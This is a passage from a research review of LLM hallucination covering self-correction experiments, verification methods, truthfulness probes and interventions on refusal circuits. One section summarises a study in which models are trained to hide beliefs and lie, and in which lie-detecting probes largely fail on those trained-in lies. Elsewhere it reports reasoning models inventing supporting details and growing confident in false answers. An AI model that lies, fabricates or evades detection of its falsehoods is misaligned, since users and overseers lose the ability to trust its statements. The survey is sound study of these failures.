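Without the stopping rule, no model improved on its first answers. The HotpotQA results are the most relevant to hallucination but also the weakest evidence, because the test had only 100 questions and GPT-4's drop from 49% to 43% is a net loss of six correct answers. Llama 2's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 64% to 37.5%, 26% or 24%, depending on how the request for a review was worded. Huang and colleagues suggest that the request itself may push a model towards another option. If so, a changed answer isn't good evidence that the model judged the first one false.

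"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" raises two further objections to the earlier work. The first is that Self-Refine appeared to help models write sentences containing a required set of words, but its first prompt gave less complete instructions than its review prompt. With full instructions at the start, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-critique lowered the score to 75.1. The second is that self-critique uses several responses per problem, so it should be compared with methods that use the same number. Copies of ChatGPT debating school mathematics problems reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while taking the most common of nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

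Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the wider literature up to May 2024. They found no major study in which a prompted model reliably corrected itself on general tasks under fair conditions. Models often revised well when they had reliable feedback, such as the result of running a program, so the bottleneck was producing that feedback. They also warned against crediting self-correction with the benefits of a search engine. If a system searches only when it checks its draft, it might have done just as well by searching before writing.

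These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024 and should not be read as limits on current systems. But a later finding suggests that greater accuracy alone may not solve the problem. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors made up a larger share of all errors in larger models.

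### Answering checking questions apart from the draft

Self-critique works better on some factual tasks if the model doesn't see its draft while checking it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its claims, answers those questions, and uses the answers to revise the draft.

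In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but when given the checking question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", it correctly answered Chicago. Kamoi and colleagues consider such lists an exception to their negative findings, because a list splits into separate claims that are much easier to check than the whole list is to produce. The checking question also starts from the person instead of the city, so it may draw on an association the model learned better.

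Dhuliawala and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 65B, a base model from 2023. When it listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were correct. It correctly answered about 70% of the individual questions used to check the names. The false names were generation failures, but the model could often have produced the information needed to reject them.

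The best version for this task raised the share of correct names from 17% to 36%. It reduced the average number of wrong names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but also reduced the number of right ones from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of over a third of the right names, though Dhuliawala and colleagues describe it as relatively small. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong name does, as in the earlier example of withheld answers.

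The results for biographies were better. The share of claims that an automatic fact-checker supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of claims per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Supported claims therefore fell from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, and unsupported claims from about 7.3 to 3.5. On a set of questions with several short answers, the model also found more of the correct answers, so the improvement did not come only from deleting claims.

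Hiding the draft contributed to this. When the model could see its draft while answering the checking questions, 60.8% of the claims in its final biographies were supported, compared with 63.7% when it answered each question separately. The larger improvement, to 71.4%, came from adding a step in which the model compared each answer with the draft. Even when the model had the right information, it didn't always correct the draft without this step. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no ones. ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true, as it did when the lawyer asked about *Varghese*.

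### Training a model to revise

Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of good revisions did little to improve its self-correction. After training on its own successful corrections, the model scored 14.2 points lower on its second attempts than on its first. Training on pairs of wrong and right solutions produced a gain of 1.8 points. When they added examples to the paired data in which a right answer stayed the same, the model's second attempts no longer corrected any wrong answers or made any right ones wrong.

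"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" identifies two reasons why supervised fine-tuning on examples of corrections often fails to teach a model to correct itself. First, the examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the fine-tuned model makes different ones and is worse at correcting them. Second, the model can satisfy the training objective by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, without learning to correct mistakes.

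SCoRe trains a model to revise its own answers through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The model practises on its own fresh attempts, so it learns from the mistakes it actually makes. The first stage rewards correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. Assigning rewards during training requires the correct answers, but the finished model revises without them.

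After SCoRe training, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second, whereas the original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts. Of this 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%. The other 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers. On programming tasks, where Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts, and most of the improvement over the original model came from correcting more wrong answers.

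They did not test SCoRe on factual questions, where a model may have nothing to work the answer out from.

### The same error in a model's own answer and in a user's message

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has that knowledge and does not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition, the experimenter inserts a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, into the model's reply and lets the model continue. In the other, the user's message contains the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply.

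The question and the error are identical in both conditions. If the model gives the right answer when the error is the user's, it must have the knowledge to do so, and ignorance can't explain why it lets the error stand in its own reply. The self-correction blind spot measures the difference:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

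The measure is zero if the error's position makes no difference and one if the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that did not reason before answering. The table gives the models' average accuracy on the three sets of questions.

| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
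| In the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

In the study that Nie cites, people with schizophrenia showed a similar asymmetry, recognising other patients' delusions as symptoms but not their own. The experiment with models is better controlled because the content is the same in both cases, but it still doesn't show whether the model failed to check its reply or checked it without effect. The conditions also differ in more than apparent authorship, since the model has to begin a new reply after an error in the user's message but can stop after an error in its own. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences.

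Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct themselves if something prompted them to reconsider. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning datasets contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such examples cut its blind spot by 76%. But every test item contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, as requests for review did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

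The injected errors involved arithmetic, the alphabet and mathematical reasoning, all of which a model can check from the question alone. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves. When these appeared in a user's message, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 10.8% of its 130 factual errors and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of its 76. At least some factual errors therefore come from a failure to use available knowledge. The cause of the rest is unclear, but these small models probably would not catch most of them even if prompted to look.

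### Whether reasoning models check facts

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and training encourages them to go back over it. They had small or negative blind spots in *Self-Correction Bench*, so the results from 2023 are a poor guide to how well newer models correct calculations. The evidence is less encouraging for facts recalled from memory.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without access to search and varied how long they reasoned. For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce false answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly was 25 percentage points higher at high reasoning effort than at low effort. In 95% of the new errors,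 the model had declined to answer at low effort.

These questions allow nearly the same comparison that two-factor theorists make between patients with and without a delusion. The same model, asked the same question, withheld an answer in one condition and stated a falsehood in the other. In one case, it first suggested that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005. Its reasoning then looked like a check of that guess, but it made up the supporting details and became "fairly sure".

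Zhao and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, and also point out that the wrong answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but 17.2% of the way through at high effort. That comparison is weak evidence because the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answers appeared after more words. Longer reasoning did reduce false answers in two of the models, Grok-3 mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, mostly because they declined more questions. On SimpleQA, 93.1% of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided at higher effort became abstentions instead of correct answers.

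Other studies also separate factual accuracy from skill at calculation. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B made more false claims than similar models that don't reason first, on six tests of long answers. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that asking models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to critique their work sometimes reduced calculation errors by 4.2% but increased hallucinations. The paper suggests that these models produced text that resembled reflection without checking anything. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models often attempted to correct themselves, but this had a limited effect on their confidence.

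Reasoning can nevertheless help a model recall facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that they almost never gave with it off. Part of this benefit did not depend on the content of the reasoning. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The filler contains no explicit check, so at least this part of the gain probably came from better candidate answers.

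The content of the reasoning also helped. It often listed facts related to the question, and giving the model a short list of those facts with reasoning switched off recovered most of the benefit. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' argument that longer reasoning can't give a model information it never stored. A quick answer may leave some stored information unused, and a moderate amount of reasoning may be enough to recover it.

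A model can also recall false facts while reasoning toward an answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked each recalled fact with a separate call to Gemini with web search, and found that false facts in the reasoning made a false final answer substantially more likely. In a simulation, accuracy rose when they preferred answers whose reasoning contained no false facts. An outside check could therefore have caught errors that the model had not corrected in its own reasoning.

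*Do I Really Know?* (2026) introduces VeriFY, a method that trains models to check their own factual answers. The model learns to draft an answer, write and answer a question that tests the draft, and check whether the two answers agree before it answers or abstains. The training examples include false drafts, but training ignores those parts so that the model doesn't learn to repeat them. Across several model families, VeriFY reduced hallucination rates by 9.7 to 53.3%, while a measure of how many correct answers the models gave fell by 0.4 to 5.7%. Like other checks based on agreement, it should work less well on errors that the model repeats in both answers.

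## Measurements of truthfulness signals inside models

Asking a model to judge or revise its answer tests only what it writes in reply. The model's internal activity might differ between true and false answers even when its output doesn't reflect the difference. Researchers look for such differences with probes, small classifiers that predict a property, such as truth, from that activity.

### How a probe works

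When a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In a model with about 7 billion parameters, the list typically has 4,096 numbers. To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, runs each one through the model, and records the activations at one layer for one token, often the last. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the label from those numbers alone, without changing the language model.

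The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, then

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until true statements tend to score close to 1 and false ones close to 0.

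If the probe is well calibrated, about 88% of the statements that score 0.88 should be true. This holds only for statements like the ones in the training set. If half of the training statements were true and the researcher applies the probe to answers that are right 90% of the time, the scores will tend to be too low, though they may still rank the answers usefully. The score is the researcher's estimate, not a degree of belief that the model reports.

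A probe has thousands of weights, so it can easily fit accidental features of its training statements. For example, a probe trained only on statements about cities might learn which countries have many cities in the list. Researchers therefore test probes on topics that were not in the training data.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, did this with 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements. They made most of the false statements by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. They used a small neural network with three hidden layers instead of a linear classifier, but the procedure was otherwise the same.

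At the best layer, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was right 71% of the time for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% of the time for Llama 2 7B. Guessing would give about 50%. When they showed OPT-6.7B a few labelled examples and asked it to label the statements itself, it was right about 54% of the time.

The classifier's scores also reflected more than a sentence's probability. OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people write the first sentence more often. The classifier scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.62.

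### Signals in a model's own answers

People had prepared those statements, so they resemble the wrong names in the Moses experiment more than hallucinations. Azaria and Mitchell also tested the classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written. Its accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and reached 71% at best after they used some of the sentences to choose a better cut-off. GPT-4 was right about 84% of the same sentences when they asked it directly. Some of the drop may be due to sentences that were hard to label. For example, the human judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but it is true in winter.

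Azaria and Mitchell argue that because a model can't revise a token it has already generated, it might write a falsehood that it could later recognise. GPT-4 completed "Pluto is the smallest" with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest. "Smallest" was a reasonable next word, because Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but it left only awkward ways to finish the sentence truthfully.

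In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied answers that four models had written freely. They found that a probe's performance depended heavily on which token it examined. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the token to examine is the last one in "Hartford", not the last one in the sentence. On trivia questions, a probe at the end of Mistral-7B-Instruct's reply had an AUROC of 0.71, while one at the end of the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85. At best, P(True) reached 0.74 and a measure based on the model's output scores for the answer tokens reached 0.75. The probe's advantage was smaller for Llama 3 8B, where it reached 0.83 and the output scores reached 0.79.

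A probe on the last token of the question reached 0.76 for Mistral. The model had not yet written an answer, so the probe must have detected something about how likely the model was to get the question right, perhaps whether the subject was familiar, rather than whether a particular answer was true. Any probe tested on a mixture of easy and hard questions could do fairly well by recognising the hard ones, which makes its results harder to interpret.

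Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one with the highest probe score. This raised accuracy on trivia and two other tasks. The gain was minimal for trivia questions that the model mostly got right, but reached 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions that it usually got wrong or answered in many different ways. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode which answer is correct and still keep generating a wrong one. They suggest that training to predict likely text may override whatever favours the truth.

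### Knowledge that the model doesn't express

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition that can be measured. They compare only answers to the same question, so a probe gains nothing by recognising that the question is hard. Take every pair that consists of one correct and one wrong answer, and let *S*(*a*) be the score that some method gives to answer *a*. By that method, the model's knowledge of the fact is

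*K* = (number of pairs with *S*(correct) > *S*(wrong)) / (number of pairs)

Perfect knowledge means *K* = 1. A method that gives every answer the same score gets zero, because ties don't count.

An external method may use only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, or P(True). An internal method may also use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average *K* than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

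One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
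| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW". When asked about each answer separately, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be right. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above the rest. But none of the probe's scores was above 0.5, so a system that withheld answers scoring below 0.5 would have withheld the correct ones too.

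The full experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and used another language model to label them. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it by hand. They trained a linear probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so that it would learn to separate right from wrong answers when the model probably contained the right one.

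The probe gave a higher *K* than any external method for all three models and all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external method, so asking a model whether an answer was correct was a better test of the answer than the model's probability of generating it. For Llama, P(True) captured most of what the probe detected.

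On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. That share falls to 7.2% when it includes only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

These are unusually clear generation failures. If the model never generates the right answer, no check on its candidates can select it. The model could still avoid a false statement by abstaining.

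The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much each fault contributes. Taking the most probable token at each step answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Using the probe to choose from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, while a perfect judge would have reached 44.3%. So about 56% of questions had no correct candidate, and another 21% had one but the probe ranked a wrong answer higher. Adding the missing correct answers to the candidates would have raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

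Some of what the probe detects may not be knowledge. The reference answer is always a properly written name of the right kind, while some of the 1,000 random samples are likely to be garbled or implausible, so the probe might favour the reference answer for that reason. Researchers could test this by adding a real but wrong name, such as the author of a different book, and counting how often the probe ranks it first. The size of the gap also depends on which external methods the researchers tried. A better way of asking the model might bring out some of the knowledge that now counts as hidden.

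### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to tell whether a model hallucinates because it never learned a fact or despite having learned it. The remedy depends on the cause, since a model that never learned a composer's birth year needs a biographical dictionary or a way to abstain, while a different prompt may be enough if it learned the year but sometimes gives another one.

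They asked each question six times with a neutral prompt, once taking the most probable tokens and five times sampling. They classed the model as knowing the correct answer if it appeared all six times and as ignorant of it if it never appeared, and they left out the remaining questions. They then asked the known questions again with prompts that might cause the model to answer incorrectly. The most misleading prompt began with three questions with wrong answers, and the mildest asked for answers that were "entirely factual and precise".

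Across two sets of questions, three models got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong. Even the mildest prompt caused some errors. Gemma 2 9B normally gave "pentahedron" as the term for a solid with five flat faces, but it answered "pentagon" when prompted to be factual.

Simhi and colleagues next added an instruction to be accurate regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors from ignorance. The contrast partly reflects how they chose the questions. A model that gave the right answer six times out of six will probably return to it after almost any change of prompt, while a model that failed all six times probably won't answer correctly. The result still helps identify which errors a prompt might fix.

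"Ignorance" here means that the answer did not appear in six attempts. *Inside-Out* found a signal favouring some answers that did not appear in 1,000 attempts, so some of what is counted as ignorance may be knowledge the model rarely expresses.

Simhi and colleagues used a linear probe to distinguish correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. It was right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes for errors despite knowledge worked better when trained on errors the model had actually made than on plausible wrong answers written for the purpose. This supports the concern that a check may work well on errors from other sources but poorly on the model's own.

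Even when two models both know the answers to a set of questions, they often get different ones wrong. The errors they shared made up only 10% to 36% of all the errors that either model made.

A probe with two outcomes has to classify every statement as true or false, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a probe with more than two outcomes, which can allow for a lack of knowledge. This seems to suit the composer's birth year better, since the model's activations may not favour any date.

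A model can also be confident when it answers wrongly despite knowing the correct answer. In their 2025 study of high-confidence errors, Simhi and colleagues compared a base version of Mistral with one trained to follow instructions. In one test, about 20% of the base model's errors on known questions had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was at least as confident in such errors as the smaller 9B version. *HACK* therefore classifies errors by knowledge and certainty separately.

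### Whether probes detect truth or something that resembles it

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30B, a larger model. The classifier again did well on topics absent from its training data, with 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. When they negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy dropped to between 37% and 41%.

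A result so far below 50% suggests that the classifier often classified a statement and its negation the same way. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53% to 60%. They conclude that the classifier had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth in simple statements but not elsewhere. Probes trained on affirmative and negated statements together have since handled negation much better, so not all probes fail this way. The failure still shows that success on an unseen topic is a weak test of whether a probe detects truth.

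Probes trained on one task also tend to work poorly on others. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most probes did better than chance, but usually no better than a simple measure based on the model's output scores. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that needed a similar skill, such as two sets of factual questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that linear classifiers trained to recognise correct answers on one task fail to transfer to others.

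Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, have a more specific suggestion about what probes pick up. They argue that activations mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something it associates with the subject, which is often but not always the truth. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" appear together in a great deal of text. A model may use that association to say correctly that Obama worked in Chicago, or to say wrongly that he was born there. (The paper's own example of a correct statement is that he studied in Chicago, which is also wrong.)

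To test this, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished factual sentences. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model predicts the answer, and measured how much the predictions changed. They called an error associated if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and unassociated otherwise, as when a model that has learned nothing about a person guesses a birthplace. They trained separate detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers, and the table gives their AUROC.

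| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The unassociated errors were easy to detect. For the associated errors, the probes were only moderately better than chance, and the answer's probability did not help. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular third of subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and 1% of its answers about the least popular. Detectors may therefore be weakest on the subjects that users ask about most.

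This result partly follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They selected wrong answers that depended on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do, so a probe that measures attention to the name was bound to separate the two poorly. The other probes are a fairer test, though the blocked connection also affects the activations at the last token. An AUROC of 0.69 is above chance (0.5), so the model may still encode some information about truth beyond recall.

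The Volvo example suggests the same. "BMW" looks like an associated error, since it presumably comes from the link between BMW and "B58", yet the probe scored it below both correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But the two papers are compatible if activations carry a strong signal of recall and a weaker signal of truth.

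Tan and colleagues found that probes did worse on errors that models repeat, which also fits Cheang and colleagues' account. A strong association concentrates the model's probability on a few answers, so the model is likely to repeat an associated error.

Tests of lie detectors provide related evidence, although lying differs from honest error. *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model that hallucinates may not believe its statement is false. The researchers trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and kept only responses where the model's written reasoning showed the belief.

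Two probes and a detector based on token probabilities worked well when models were prompted to lie, with a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when lies and honest statements counted equally. When models told lies they had been trained to tell, the median accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues note that they had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. The study shows again that a probe can fail when falsehoods arise in a different way from those it was trained on, but it provides little evidence about how well a probe would detect an invented birth year.

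### Flagging invented names as a model writes

A detector can be useful if it checks specific kinds of claims rather than truth in general. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on names, dates, places and citations in long answers. These have a clear beginning and end, so a probe can score them while the model is still writing. Such a probe should catch an invented case like *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

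They prompted models for detailed answers on many subjects, including court cases and academic references. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then marked each name or other detail as supported or not. They used these labels to train a linear probe near the end of the network, with the formula above except that a high score now means "invented". Each name or other detail gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002".

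For Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, which rose to 0.90 when Obeso and colleagues also trained small additions to the model's layers. Semantic entropy adapted to long text reached 0.71. It also takes more computation than the probe, which adds almost none, because it requires sampling further answers. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short trivia questions, but training on short answers was not enough for long ones.

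The labels are imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages with inserted errors, the labelling system caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. It also counted details as invented when it could not find enough information about them, so a probe may learn to flag real but obscure people, such as minor composers.

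Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one model could detect hallucinations in text written by other models. The signal therefore can't depend entirely on what happened inside the model that made up the name. The probe may instead be detecting something closer to unfamiliarity, which would also be present in a second model processing the name. This would fit Cheang and colleagues' results, since a made-up citation probably has few learned associations and is the kind of error that probes detect well. Probes that detect invented names might still not catch a false claim about a familiar one, such as that Obama was born in Chicago.

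### What a readable signal proves

A successful probe shows that a classifier can use a model's activations to predict whether an answer is right, but not that the model itself uses this information. Similarly, a passenger could learn to estimate a car's speed from the vibration of the seat, even though the vibration doesn't control the speed. Researchers also train the classifier on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples that pick out the relevant pattern. The model doesn't have this help, and its later layers may not respond to that pattern at all.

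Orgad and colleagues found the truthfulness signal strongest at the answer tokens, when the model can still add a correction but can't withdraw what it has written. The signal at the end of the question comes early enough to prevent a false answer, but it can only indicate that the model is likely to be wrong, not which candidate answer is right.

A model may write 1847 as a composer's birth year even when a probe gives that answer a low score. This does not show that the model failed to use a reliable signal of the error. The signal may have appeared only after the model selected the year, or the probe may have combined pieces of information that the model never combines.

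Obeso and colleagues built a demonstration in which the system abstains when the probe's score is high. The score affects the answer because programmers connected the two, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the original model had any such connection. To find one, researchers have to change the activations themselves and see whether the model's answer changes.

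## Interventions on the circuits that decide whether a model knows

Researchers can test whether a signal affects a model's answers by removing it to see whether a behaviour disappears, or adding it to see whether the behaviour appears. Since any large disturbance may alter what a model writes, careful researchers also make a change of similar size in a random direction for comparison.

Removing a signal from a model is the closest equivalent to studying a person with brain damage, such as the patients with frontal lobe damage studied by Tranel and colleagues. But an intervention far stronger than anything in normal operation can mislead, because it shows what the signal can do, which may differ from what it usually does.

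### Refusal as the default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer or decline a question about a person. They trained a second network to reproduce part of Haiku's computation using *features*, units that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a first name or a medical symptom. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others, then tested the main links by changing features in Haiku itself.

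Without the chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". It had no information about anyone of that name, but such sentences usually end with a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure called Michael Batkin. The researchers explained the difference as a competition inside the model:

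1. The question activates features related to sport, which push the model towards naming one.
2. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push it towards an apology.
3. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. This seems to happen by default with any name.
4. If the name is familiar, as Michael Jordan's is, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

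On this account, Haiku doesn't need any evidence that Batkin is obscure in order to decline. It declines because nothing cancels the refusal.

The interventions mostly supported this. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The Batkin result looks like a generation failure, because the push towards naming a sport was already there and produced a false answer once the researchers turned off the refusal.

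### A familiar name and an unknown fact

The same circuit may explain one real hallucination. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist known for work on deep learning, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

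Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Suppressing the features eventually made Haiku decline the Karpathy question, and activating them made it hallucinate about Batson. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently stopped the model from refusing, even though it couldn't name one of his papers.

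Haiku lacked the information in both cases but stated a falsehood in only one, and the researchers identified a difference that affected the outcome. However, this is only one comparison, and they chose their examples from prompts where the method gave results they could interpret.

Other results fitted less well. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal levels, so the researchers suspected they had found only part of the mechanism. They also left open whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on whose name is in the question.

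### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar signals in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

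To look for a signal, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. If *f* is the share of names on which a direction is active, its score for detecting unknown names is

*s* = *f*(unknown) − *f*(known)

A direction that was active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. Ferrando and colleagues scored each direction separately on players, films, cities and songs, and chose the one with the highest minimum score, so that it had to work for all four. The best directions were in the middle layers. The one they chose in the smaller model was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", but not on the real names. They selected a second direction for known names in the same way.

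They then steered the model by adding one of these directions to its activations:

*x*(new) = *x* + α*d*

Here *x* is the list of activations at a token, *d* is the direction, and α sets the strength. The intervention was applied at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

The main test put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the 2B model. Adding the "unknown" direction raised its refusals to almost 100% for every type of name. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals for three of the four types. In one example, the model declined to say when Wilson Brown, an invented player, was born, but gave his birthday as 1 August 1994 after the "known" direction was added. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline to say where LeBron James was born. The 9B model showed similar but weaker effects.

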